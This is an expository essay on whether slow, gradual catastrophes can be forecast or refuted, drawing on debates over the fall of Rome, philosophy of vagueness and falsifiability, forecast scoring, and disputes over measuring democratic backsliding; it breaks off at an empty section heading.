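# Can a catastrophe with no single decisive moment be forecast or falsified?

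## What is a catastrophe with no single decisive moment?

A gradual catastrophe is a severe and lasting loss that builds up over years rather than occurring in a single event. The erosion of a democracy can take this form, as can a society's slow loss of control over its institutions. Forecasters have trouble with such losses because they usually check a forecast by waiting until the stated date and seeing whether the event has happened. Historians have the same trouble with past losses, and the case they have argued about most is probably the fall of the western Roman Empire.

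Textbooks date the end of the western Roman Empire to 476, when the barbarian commander Odoacer deposed a boy emperor, Romulus Augustulus. Writers of the time barely mention the event (Fröhlich 2025, *The Historiographical Crisis of the Fifth Century*). Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, traced the date to Constantinople, the eastern capital, where an official named Marcellinus wrote a chronicle in about 518. It contains the earliest surviving definite statement that the empire ended in 476. Marcellinus also wrote that the western empire fell in 454, when the general Aetius was murdered. The eastern emperor and Odoacer both continued to recognise another emperor, Julius Nepos, until he died in Dalmatia in 480. Romulus's father had driven Nepos out of Italy in 475.

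Croke has a good explanation for the silence, which is that nobody in September 476 could tell whether the West would get another emperor, as it had after earlier gaps. When Libius Severus died in November 465, the throne stood empty for about a year and a half. The gap that began in 476 became the end of the empire because Constantinople never sent another emperor, and that took years to become clear. Even someone who knew every fact about the day Romulus lost his throne would not have known whether it marked the end of the empire.

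Other dates have supporters. Grablevsky (2024), in *When Did the Roman Empire Fall?*, looked for a year that combined political, military and symbolic catastrophe. The Goths' sack of Rome in 410 was a terrible shock, but the West was stable again within a decade. In 476 little changed in practice. By 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, there had been no real empire for centuries. Grablevsky prefers 468, when a huge joint expedition failed to retake North Africa from the Vandals, and argues that this was the West's last chance to recover. Stating the criteria makes clear what the disagreement is about, though a reader who cares mainly about symbols will still choose 410 given the same facts. The accepted facts can also change. *Key Event in the Fall of the Roman Empire* (2025) reports research that casts doubt on whether the barbarian crossing of the Rhine in 406, long a favourite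 turning point, happened as the sources describe.

Historians also disagree about whether "fall" is the right word. One school holds that the western empire was never destroyed and instead changed by absorbing its new barbarian populations. Walter Goffart, a member of this school, called the process "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Ward-Perkins and Heather (2005), in *The Fall of Rome*, reject this. Both think the invasions were violent and the break was real, and Heather stresses that the central authority which had unified much of western Europe for 500 years had ceased to exist by 500. Although they agree on most of the story, they disagree about when it ended. Ward-Perkins sees little significance in 476, because the last emperor had lost almost all effective power long before. Heather thinks the date matters, because any attempt to hold an imperial structure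 together finally unravelled between 468 and 476.

Part of the difficulty is that an empire is many things at once. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), a series of blog essays on the debate, treats culture, institutions and living conditions separately, and these need not have failed together. Physical evidence supports this. Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, measured metal pollution in a core of river sediment from beside a Roman town in Yorkshire. Iron production dipped only slightly after Roman administration withdrew in about 410, then rose until the middle of the sixth century before falling sharply. The dating of that stretch of the core is loose, so only trends over several decades are reliable. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce*, a study of 258 ancient genomes, finds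 a major change in the population of southern Germany that coincides with the collapse of Roman state structures in the late fifth century. The two findings concern different places and different things, so both can be right, but using each as the sole measure of the fall would give dates a couple of generations apart.

In a 1984 book, the German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 proposed causes of Rome's fall. Michael Kempe notes that Demandt drew them from more than 500 recorded opinions, ancient and modern. An English version of the list, the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes both centralization and decentralization, both militarism and pacifism, and gout. Näf (2015) reports in a review that the count had reached 227 by the second edition, and recalls that an Oxford critic found the original project bizarre. The total includes every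 proposal regardless of support, and most have few defenders today. Still, Pisa Sánchez (2025) describes the debate over why the West ended as nowhere near consensus.

### Four shapes

Some of these disputes are about what kind of catastrophe the fall of Rome was. Writers on AI risk distinguish decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. It helps to divide the accumulative ones further, because they differ in which of their parts a historian or forecaster could date.

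The simplest form of catastrophe is a single event. On 29 May 1453, after a siege of almost two months, Ottoman troops stormed Constantinople, and the last emperor died in the fighting. Grablevsky thinks the long shrinkage of the eastern empire had already made the end inevitable, so knowing the exact date of the city's fall does not establish when it became unavoidable.

A catastrophe can also begin when a system crosses a hidden threshold before any damage shows. Suppose fishing boats take so many young cod that the remaining adults can no longer replace themselves. Catches may stay good for several years because the older fish remain. Port records will show when the catch collapsed, but a biologist can only estimate when the stock crossed the threshold, usually afterwards and with a model of the fish population. Climate scientists worry that some ice sheets and ocean currents behave in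 this way. Heather's account of Rome also includes a possible threshold. He argues that by 410 enough barbarian groups were inside the western empire to start a vicious circle, in which battles used up the army while lost farmland cut the taxes that paid for it. Grablevsky nonetheless describes the situation in 468 as just about salvageable, which is compatible with Heather's argument only if a victory could still have broken the circle.

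Steady erosion has no threshold. A sloping field with 20 centimetres of topsoil might lose a millimetre a year, with each lost millimetre doing about as much harm as the last. An inspector who calls the field ruined at 12 centimetres will date the loss twenty years earlier than one who waits for 10. Nothing happens in either year that did not happen the year before. The inspectors can only date when a measured quantity passes a line that somebody has chosen. The "transformation" view of Rome comes closest to this pattern, though its supporters might not call the result a loss.

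The remaining shape is slow weakening followed by a trigger. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a house on a hillside. Engineers cannot say when it will slide, but they can estimate how fast the risk rises with the steepness of the hill, the type of soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. After the slide, people will know its date and probably the name of the storm that triggered it, but there was no date on which the house became unsafe, because its hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet) rose gradually.

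A slide becomes much more likely over a decade if the yearly risk rises. Suppose two houses each have a 1% chance of a slide in the first year. If the first house's risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one slide within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. If the second house's risk climbs by one percentage point each year, reaching 10% in the tenth, the chance over the decade is about 43%.

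Heather rejects the idea that the fourth-century empire was in decline, but he does describe its reserves being used up before the crisis came. The rise of a rival superpower in Persia tied down about a third of Rome's forces in the east and took most of the spare revenue. When the Huns then set other peoples moving against the European frontier, the empire had little left to respond with.

### What a forecaster needs

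A forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong has an outcome, a deadline, a probability and a way to settle the question. Tetlock and his co-authors, for example, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of whether particular countries would officially declare, within 5, 10 or 25 years, that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. The question required a declaration and a test because some countries, such as Israel, had the weapons without admitting it.

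Forecasters check wording of this kind with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. In the year 470, the question "Will the western empire fall by the end of 480?" would have failed, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether an exiled emperor in Dalmatia counts, and whether a barbarian king who rules Italy in the name of Constantinople does. The question "Will an emperor whom Constantinople recognises be living in Italy on 1 January 481?" passes, because the clairvoyant can immediately answer no.

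A clear question can still fail to identify the event it is meant to detect. The answer to the same question for 1 January 466 is also no, because Severus had just died and nobody had replaced him. A forecaster who treated that answer as the fall of the empire would have announced it too early, because a new emperor took the throne in April 467.

The four shapes raise different difficulties here. The outcome of a single event is easy to settle (by 1454 nobody disputed who held Constantinople), but its probability is hard to estimate. With a hidden threshold, the outcome itself is hard to settle. "Will the cod stock pass the point of no return by 2030?" may have a definite answer that a clairvoyant could give, but in 2031 the fishermen and biologists may have no way to find it out. So besides passing the clairvoyance test, a question must have an answer that people can find within a useful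 time.

Steady erosion has no definite outcome until somebody sets a threshold, after which forecasting and testing are fairly easy. Slow weakening with a trigger has a clear outcome, the slide, but no natural deadline. If an engineer correctly puts the risk at 43% over ten years, the house will probably still be standing at the end of the decade, and the neighbours may well decide that the warning was a false alarm.

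This is why forecasters score probabilities over many questions. The usual measure is the mean squared error, or Brier score. It is the average of (*f* − *x*)² across the questions, where *f* is the forecaster's probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

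Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives five events a probability of 0.8 and another five a probability of 0.2. Four events in the first group happen and one in the second does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a mean squared error of 0.16. A colleague who gives all ten events a probability of 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated, because five of them happened, but has a mean squared error of 0.25. The first forecaster's error is lower because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

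Scores and calibration are both harder to interpret for slow catastrophes. Where change is rare, a forecaster can score well by always predicting no change. In the 25-year nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored, 5 of 42 resolved yes, so someone who answered 0% every time would have scored about 0.12 without any insight, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A fair test therefore compares forecasters with simple rules like that one. The catastrophe people care about most may also be a single case. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of collapse by some date, another gives 30%, and nothing collapses, they score 0.01 and 0.09. Calibration describes a series of forecasts, and a single outcome can't show which forecaster understood the process better.

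### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about slow decline often confuse three questions: whether the process is real, whether anyone can forecast it, and whether a forecast of it could be shown wrong. These questions can have different answers. Surveyors may measure a hillside creeping downhill every year, and so know that the process is real, but still be unable to predict the date of the landslide. An astrologer who announces that a kingdom will end next Tuesday has described no real process, but the prediction will be shown wrong if the kingdom still exists on Wednesday.

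Late in the fourth century the historian Ammianus Marcellinus remarked that Rome was sliding into old age. If Heather is right that the evidence from that century points to economic and political vigour, it is doubtful that Ammianus was describing anything real. Heather and Ward-Perkins lean different ways on whether anyone could have foreseen the end. Ward-Perkins thinks a few strokes of better luck might have saved the West, while Heather gives more weight to long-term changes among the peoples beyond the frontier, which a well-placed observer might have noticed. Nothing that happened afterwards could have shown Ammianus wrong, because he gave no date and did not say what old age would look like. Another five centuries of empire would have fitted his remark about as well as the collapse did.

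## Does a blurred boundary make a claim impossible to refute?

Ammianus could easily have added a date to his remark. Defining "old age" would have been harder, because "old", like "decline" and "democracy", has no exact boundary. But a claim is not necessarily impossible to refute because its main word is blurred.

Philosophers have argued about such words since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides is thought to have devised the sorites paradox (*soros* is Greek for heap). One grain of wheat is not a heap. Adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and by repeating this step we conclude that a million grains are not a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument also works in reverse. If removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, we can take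 grains from a heap of a million until one is left, and that grain must still be a heap.

Political decline can follow the same pattern. Suppose a government makes 200 small changes over twenty years, such as moving a polling station, letting a broadcaster's licence lapse, or lowering the retirement age for judges. No single change ends the democracy. Sorites reasoning then leads to the plainly false conclusion that the country is still a democracy after the 200th change, when the ruling party stands unopposed and its critics are in prison. A minister could defend each change by correctly saying that it does not end democracy, even though the 200 changes together do.

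Venezuela is a similar case. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in an extract on the American Academy in Berlin's website, describe the country's 2012 election as free but not fair. The government jailed a major opposition leader in 2014, yet the opposition won a landslide in the 2015 legislative elections. Venezuela was widely recognized as an autocracy only in 2017, nearly two decades after Hugo Chávez first won the presidency. People can also be sure that a country has crossed the boundary without knowing when. In *Foreign Affairs*, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt judge that the United States has "crossed the line" into competitive authoritarianism, in which parties compete in elections but incumbents routinely abuse their power to punish critics. Anyone who disagrees can argue from evidence about courts and elections, and neither side needs to say when the crossing happened.

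### Questions that land in the unclear zone

Philosophers explain borderline cases in several ways, and these explanations imply different ways to handle a question such as "Will this country be a democracy on 1 January 2030?"

Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson, think the boundary is sharp but hidden. They would say that one of the 200 changes ended the democracy and that nobody can find out which. In Williamson's version, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can know the whole pattern of use or the rule that leads from use to boundary. Even supporters admit that this is hard to believe. If they are right, the question about 2030 always has a correct answer, just as the question about the cod stock's point of no return does, though possibly no panel of judges could discover it.

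Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. They accept that some change ended the democracy, since every precise definition draws the line somewhere, but deny that this is true of any particular change. Critics find that combination very odd. In practice, if the country ends up in the unclear zone, the question has no answer and the organisers should cancel it.

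A third group holds that truth comes in degrees, so that "this country is a democracy" might be 0.4 true. A scorer could put 0.4 into the Brier formula in place of 1 or 0, and a forecast of 0.9 would then score (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. But somebody has to justify the 0.4, and a single scale may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, with neither clearly redder than the other. Similarly, it is hard to rank a country with fair elections and captured courts against one with rigged elections and independent courts.

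Judges who have to rule anyway could borrow an approach from *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams, 2013). In the paper's example, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha, who cares only about himself, must decide whether to pay 100 dollars now so that Omega gets thousands. If the machine simply gave him a 50% chance of survival, he could compare expected values. On Williams's numbers, these are 0 for paying and −40 for not paying, so he should pay. With indeterminacy, he has no probability to multiply by. Williams finds little consensus even on what attitude to take towards a claim one knows to be indeterminate, and proposes that Alpha choose arbitrarily but keep his later choices consistent with the first. A panel could treat borderline countries the same way, ruling either way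 on the first and then following its own precedent.

The ruling may also depend on when it is made. The philosopher Diana Raffman hypothesizes that when a speaker in a sorites series switches from one verdict to the other, they also become disposed to reclassify some of the cases just before the switch. If so, judges who decided in 2017 that Venezuela was an autocracy might also have said that it was already one in 2014, though they would not have said so at the time.

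Some cases are only temporarily unclear. An older entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry can settle, from cases that are borderline only relative to some method. For example, it may be impossible to tell on election night whether officials stuffed enough ballot boxes to change the result, but the answer may be obvious once historians open the archives.

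All of these accounts agree about clear cases. If someone forecasts that a country will still be a democracy in 2030, and by then the ruling party has banned all the others, the forecast is false. If "democracy" has a hidden boundary, the country has crossed it. The country has also crossed every line that could reasonably be drawn, and if truth comes in degrees, the claim that it is a democracy is almost entirely false. A vague word therefore makes some outcomes impossible to settle, and the range of those outcomes itself has blurred edges, but an outcome well outside that range can still refute the claim.

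### Why "eventually" cannot fail

Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to a contrast he saw as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which Newtonian physicists thought very unlikely, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler, by contrast, could explain any human behaviour. He wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

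Whether a claim can be refuted depends largely on its logical form. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", though no number of black ravens can prove it. One white raven would prove "there is a white raven somewhere", but no search can refute it, because there is always somewhere left to look. "This democracy will eventually collapse" has the same form as the second claim, with years in place of locations. A collapse in 2090 would confirm it, but survival past 2090 would not refute it, because the democracy could still collapse later.

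Without a deadline, a sharper definition of collapse would not make a forecast refutable. "A man named Romulus will one day be emperor in Rome again" is very precise, but nobody will ever be able to refute it. "This country will be a dictatorship by the end of 2035" uses a vaguer term, but a peaceful transfer of power after a fair election in December 2035 would refute it. Popper made a similar point about coin tosses. Nobody can refute the claim that every head is followed sooner or later by a tail, but two heads in a row refute the claim that a tail always comes next.

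A deadline that passes without the catastrophe refutes only the dated claim. The believer can still say it will happen eventually and name another date. The deadline must also be counted from a fixed day, because a forecast of "within ten years" that is renewed every January never expires. A forecaster with no particular year in mind can state a hazard rate, which at least commits them to a probability for each year.

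### Blaming something else

Even when a dated prediction fails, the idea behind it may still be true. Suppose a researcher believes that a government is suppressing the press, and predicts that an index of press freedom will fall by at least five points next year. The prediction also assumes, for instance, that journalists answer the survey honestly and that the compilers weigh the answers as they did before. If the index holds steady, the belief about suppression or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but the researcher cannot deduce which from the result alone.

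The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine's example was a belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who looks and sees none could keep the belief by deciding that they are on the wrong street or, as a last resort, that they are hallucinating.

Protecting a theory in this way is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit by postulating another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the two cases to show that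 it is not obvious in advance which belief to give up.

Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell good rescues of a theory from bad ones. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) described a research programme as a hard core of central claims inside a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when predictions fail. He thought Popper had been too quick to call for refutation, because every theory always faces anomalies, and some Newtonians would have struggled as much as some Marxists to say what would make them give up their theory. A programme is progressive if it leads to the discovery of new and unexpected facts, as Newton's did when Halley predicted the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch it to fit facts already known. Lakatos gave the example of Marxists, who had predicted that the first socialist revolution would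 come in the most industrially developed society and explained the failure after it came in Russia.

The press researcher might defend the claim by saying that journalists were afraid to answer the survey honestly. That defense is respectable if it leads to a new prediction that is then confirmed, for example that anonymous interviews will reveal much more self-censorship than signed questionnaires. Saying only that the suppression is too subtle for the index to detect is a degenerate defense, because it makes no new prediction.

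Lakatos's test has a weakness that matters particularly for theories of slow decline. He asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may take decades to produce anything, and he set no limit on the lenience. Critics could therefore have to wait decades before they were entitled to object to a theory about a fifty-year decline.

### Refutation by degrees

Most serious claims about decline are also probabilistic, and no finite set of observations strictly contradicts a probability. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Popper accepted this, and held that scientists reject such hypotheses in practice by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out. They then have to set another boundary, between results that are improbable enough to rule out and those that are not. Bayesians instead lower their confidence in a hypothesis gradually as evidence against it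 comes in.

A degree of belief can be understood as a betting rate, a definition that Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, quotes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Someone who believes a claim to degree 50% would be willing to pay £5 for a ticket worth £10 if the claim is true. Evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

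Suppose the press index has a 0.8 probability of falling by five points in a given year if serious decline is under way, and 0.3 if it is not. A year without such a fall then has a probability of 0.2 under decline and 0.7 otherwise. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that serious decline is under way, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to odds of 2 to 7, or about 22%, after one such year. After three such years the odds are 8 to 343, or about 2%. Someone who started at 90% would be at about 17% after the same three years.

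This works only if the three years are independent. If the compilers mostly copy last year's score, an observer may learn little more from three years without a fall than from one, and their belief should stay nearer 22%.

Nobody knows that the right figures are exactly 0.8 and 0.3. Mahtani makes the same complaint about degrees of belief in general. A person asked how likely it is that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard might say 0.352, but could just as easily say 0.353. The imprecision does limited harm here. If the probabilities of a fall are 0.7 and 0.4, three years without one still lower belief from 50% to 11%. An observer who can say only that the true figures lie between these two pairs has still learned a lot.

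Changing the figures afterwards is much worse. Suppose that after three steady years the believer says the decline is too subtle to affect the index. The probability of a steady year is now 0.7 with or without decline, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50% however many steady years pass. A fall in the index would also no longer support the claim of decline. Someone who cites the index when it falls but calls the decline subtle when it doesn't is choosing between two sets of likelihoods after seeing the result.

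A believer who takes subtle decline seriously can include it from the start. Suppose they give 50% to no decline, 40% to decline that the index would detect and 10% to decline that it would not. Three steady years reduce their total belief in decline from 50% to about 18%, nearly all of it in the subtle kind. Further steady years cannot reduce it below one in six, because the index cannot distinguish subtle decline from none. Anyone can therefore work out in advance how far steady years could lower the belief, and see how much of the remaining belief the index cannot test.

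The blurred boundary of "decline" has played little part in any of this. A claim becomes hard to test when nobody says by what date the index should fall, how far it should fall, or how probable the fall would be if the claim were false. Defenders of an undated claim can always say the fall is still to come, and if no size was stated, they can count a small dip as a fall one year and as noise the next.

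### Harms that are really hidden

One objection to strict rules is that some harms escape every indicator chosen in advance, so the people who notice them would be judged wrong. Catches from an overfished cod stock, for example, stay good for years after the damage. In Venezuela, an observer who had chosen "the opposition can still win a national election" as a sign of democratic health would have counted the opposition's landslide in 2015 as evidence against decline, two years before the country's autocracy was widely acknowledged. Political scientists still dispute how much of today's democratic backsliding is too subtle for the usual measures to detect.

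This reply is right about single indicators, but a harm hidden from one measure is often visible in another. A survey of young fish could reveal the trouble before the catches did, and critics of the Venezuelan government could point to its control of much of the media in 2012 and the jailing of an opposition leader in 2014. Their case would have been stronger if they had named those signs beforehand, but a sign noticed late can still suggest a new hypothesis, which then has to be tested on different observations. The astronomers who proposed Vulcan made a reasonable guess and said where the planet should be, so others could look for it, and they did not find it.

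Sometimes a believer in decline can explain why the index stays steady. Perhaps a government that is undermining the press also protects its score, so that the index has a 90% chance of holding steady if there is decline and a 70% chance if there isn't. A steady year would then raise belief in decline from 50% to 56%. This theory is legitimate and testable, but anyone who holds it has to count a falling index as evidence against decline.

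That leaves harms for which nobody can name any sign, at any date. Such a harm could be real, and Popper never thought untestable ideas were worthless. Someone might take precautions against it if the harm would be bad enough and the precautions are cheap. But no observation has supported their belief in it. In the index example, the one-in-six probability that remains however long the index stays steady comes entirely from the 10% the believer assigned at the start.

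## Which indicators can stand in for the decline itself?

People who disagree about a slow decline can sometimes agree on an indicator, a measurable stand-in for an outcome nobody can measure directly. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on one, the price of raw materials. Ehrlich believed that a growing population would make raw materials scarce, while Simon believed that scarcity leads people to find new deposits and substitutes. Simon offered to bet that any raw material would be cheaper on any date Ehrlich chose, as long as it was more than a year away.

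Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980, and the two sides agreed to price the same quantities ten years later, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals were then worth more than $1,000, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they were worth less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost 58% of its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

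The terms of this bet were clear enough to leave no doubt about who won, but the result showed much less about scarcity. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the same terms to metal prices since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in about 61% of ten-year periods. Prices were high in 1980, and some of the later fall had little to do with either man's theory. Tin, for example, crashed in 1985 when the international cartel that had propped up its price ran out of money.

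In 1995 Simon offered another bet, that almost any measure of human welfare, such as life expectancy, would improve. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied with fifteen trends of their own, among them rising temperatures, shrinking tropical forests and less rice and wheat grown per person. Simon refused, and no second bet took place. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track. Ehrlich and Schneider thought their trends mattered because people can go on living longer for decades while they degrade the soil and climate they depend on.

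### What an indicator has to do

An indicator is valid if it changes because the outcome changes. In 1985, the price of tin was easy to observe but a poor guide to scarcity. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, give an extreme example of the same problem, a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name includes "democratic". Every observer would get the same answer, but the rule would classify North Korea as a democracy.

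An indicator should also cover what is declining. Five metals cannot represent soil, forests and fisheries, and an indicator may be missing for the places where things are going wrong. It should be timely as well. Life expectancy might fall only long after the soil is damaged, too late to serve as a warning.

The last requirement is that people with a stake in the indicator shouldn't be able to change it without changing the outcome. Some researchers look for election fraud in the second digits of reported vote counts, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that once researchers publish this method, officials can randomise the digits, which makes the test worse at detecting fraud.

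An indicator should track what people care about and react early to a decline, but these requirements conflict. Simon's measures of welfare were close to what people care about but might react late. Ehrlich's trends might react early, but a smaller forest does not necessarily make anyone worse off. Political scientists have had much the same argument about whether to judge the state of a democracy by its election results or by the condition of its press and courts.

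### Incumbents still lose elections

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) examines whether the widely reported global decline of democracy shows up in facts that anyone can check. It distinguishes objective indicators from subjective ones. Qualified people who have the facts will agree on an objective indicator, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. A subjective indicator, such as whether the election was fair, depends on specialists' judgement.

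They gave most weight to whether incumbents lose. Rulers ban opposition parties, take over television stations and put loyalists in charge of elections largely to stay in power, so if these methods were spreading, ruling parties should be winning more often. But the rate at which ruling parties lost had been roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. An index of whether voters had a real choice of parties (a single number combined from several indicators by a stated rule) rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed there.

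Limits on rulers looked steady as well. Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal were as common as before or slightly more so. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the period. Only the evidence on the press was mixed. Governments had jailed more and more journalists since about 2000, while the number of journalists murdered for their work had fallen since about 2008.

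Little and Meng then averaged twelve of these indicators, leaving out the figures on journalists and on evaded term limits. In 2020 the average was close to its highest level ever. They think the evidence does not justify claims of a major global decline in democracy, though they name Hungary and Venezuela as places where it has declined.

The expert-coded indices had been falling slightly. The best known come from Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since the 1970s, and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg. V-Dem's electoral index, averaged over 167 countries, fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

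*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) averages V-Dem's liberal index in two ways. If each country counts equally, the world is back to its 1995 level, about 10% below the peak. If each person counts equally, it is back to its 1978 level, 30% below the peak. Headlines about collapse usually use the second average, which depends heavily on a few very large countries, especially India. Both are reasonable summaries, but their dates are 17 years apart, so a forecast is ambiguous unless it specifies which average it uses.

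### How V-Dem arrives at a score

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how far the government censors the media, rather than how democratic a country is. They answer on a scale with a description for each level. Usually five or more experts answer each question about a country. Two of the electoral index's five components, the share of citizens who may vote and whether officials are elected, are observable. The other three, on clean elections, free association and free expression, rely mainly on experts. The liberal index adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and individual liberties.

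Experts rating the same country often disagree by almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. Suppose five experts have rated a country's elections 3 for years, and then one of them starts giving 2. The model will treat that expert as less reliable, and the country's score will hardly change. If all five start giving 2, the score will fall whether the elections got worse or the experts got stricter, because the model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant.

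Little and Meng express this as a simple sum:

change in the average score = real change + change in the bias that experts share

Expert bias distorts the trend only if it changes over time. If experts have always been 0.05 too harsh, the scores are too low every year but rise and fall correctly. However, a shared shift of only 0.037 toward harsher scoring would account for the whole fall in V-Dem's electoral average between 2012 and 2022.

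### Stricter judges or subtler rulers

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the two kinds of indicator. One is that the experts have changed. News coverage of democratic backsliding grew enormously in the 2010s, so experts may hear about abuses that would once have gone unreported, or judge the same abuse more severely than before. Many experts live in the United States, where worries about democracy at home could affect how they see other countries. The people who volunteer to rate countries may also be those most worried about democracy.

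The other explanation is that rulers have changed their methods. A president who once would have stuffed ballot boxes might now have a friendly businessman buy the main television channel. Experts can notice this, but it won't show up in a count of banned parties. There is some evidence of such a shift. Little and Meng cite a finding that elected leaders, rather than soldiers, were responsible for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, for about 90%.

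They doubt that subtler methods explain the whole gap. If rulers had become better at tilting elections without being noticed, they should be winning more of them. This is their best argument, but it has a weakness they partly acknowledge, which is that governments may have become less popular over the same years. A party that would have lost by six points in a fair contest, and gains four from its control of television, still loses, and its defeat counts as a sign of healthy democracy in the turnover figures. For the rate of losses to stay flat, though, growing unpopularity would have to cancel out growing manipulation almost exactly across the world, which is possible but which nobody in the dispute has shown.

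### Are the observable indicators any good?

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, replied that Little and Meng's indicators are poor measures of democracy. On the twelve-part average, China scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Its score drops to 0.75 only in 2018, when Xi Jinping removes the presidential term limit. Turkey gets its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

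Little and Meng answer in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they built the average to summarise world trends and warned readers not to use it for single countries. That is a fair defence against the complaint that China's level is wrong, since a constant error does not affect a trend. It is a weaker defence against errors in how China's score changes. The score doubled in 1982 because of a clause in China's constitution, and such errors do affect the trend, although they may cancel out across many countries.

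Many of the indicators are also very easy to score well on. On one seven-point scale of how competitive a legislature is, a country reaches the top as soon as the largest party wins less than 75% of the seats, so a government can do a lot of damage before it loses a point. At least a quarter of the twelve indicators are missing in 43% of country-years (a country-year is one country in one year), and they are missing more often where V-Dem records a decline. Little and Meng reply that many of the gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections and so have no winner to record. The gaps are still a problem, because a country that stops holding elections may drop out of the average just when it should lower it.

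Knutsen and colleagues also argue that every indicator involves some judgement. When two people independently coded facts about elections for one of Little and Meng's main sources, they agreed on average 83% of the time, and on some questions only 58%. Coders have to decide, for instance, whether a president's chosen successor counts as the incumbent party's candidate. Little and Meng accept this but point out that V-Dem itself separates factual variables from expert ones and treats only the expert ones as uncertain.

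Freedom House's objection is about what the indicators cover. Gorokhovskaia's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* describes how the organisation gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. The global average fell from about 62 out of 100 in the mid-2000s to 57.9 in 2022, mostly because of civil liberties. Scores for the conduct of elections hardly changed and even improved slightly for several years. Freedom House therefore largely agrees with Little and Meng about elections but disagrees with them about how much everything else should count.

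Her examples weaken the case for using figures on journalists as an indicator, because a regime that has frightened or shut down most of its critics has few left to kill. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 31 journalists murdered in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, but no one thinks the Russian press became freer. In Nicaragua it counted two murders since 1993 and two journalists in prison. But the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 alone, and it also seized newspapers' ink and paper.

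The Nicaraguan case also suggests what to measure. Freedom House relies on analysts to weigh closed outlets, seizures of paper and suspended radio programmes, but a researcher could count these in every country and see whether they are rising. Little and Meng ask for this kind of data. Until someone collects it, the lack of a decline in observable indicators is mainly a finding about elections and constitutional rules, because governments and researchers already record those.

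### Have the experts become stricter?

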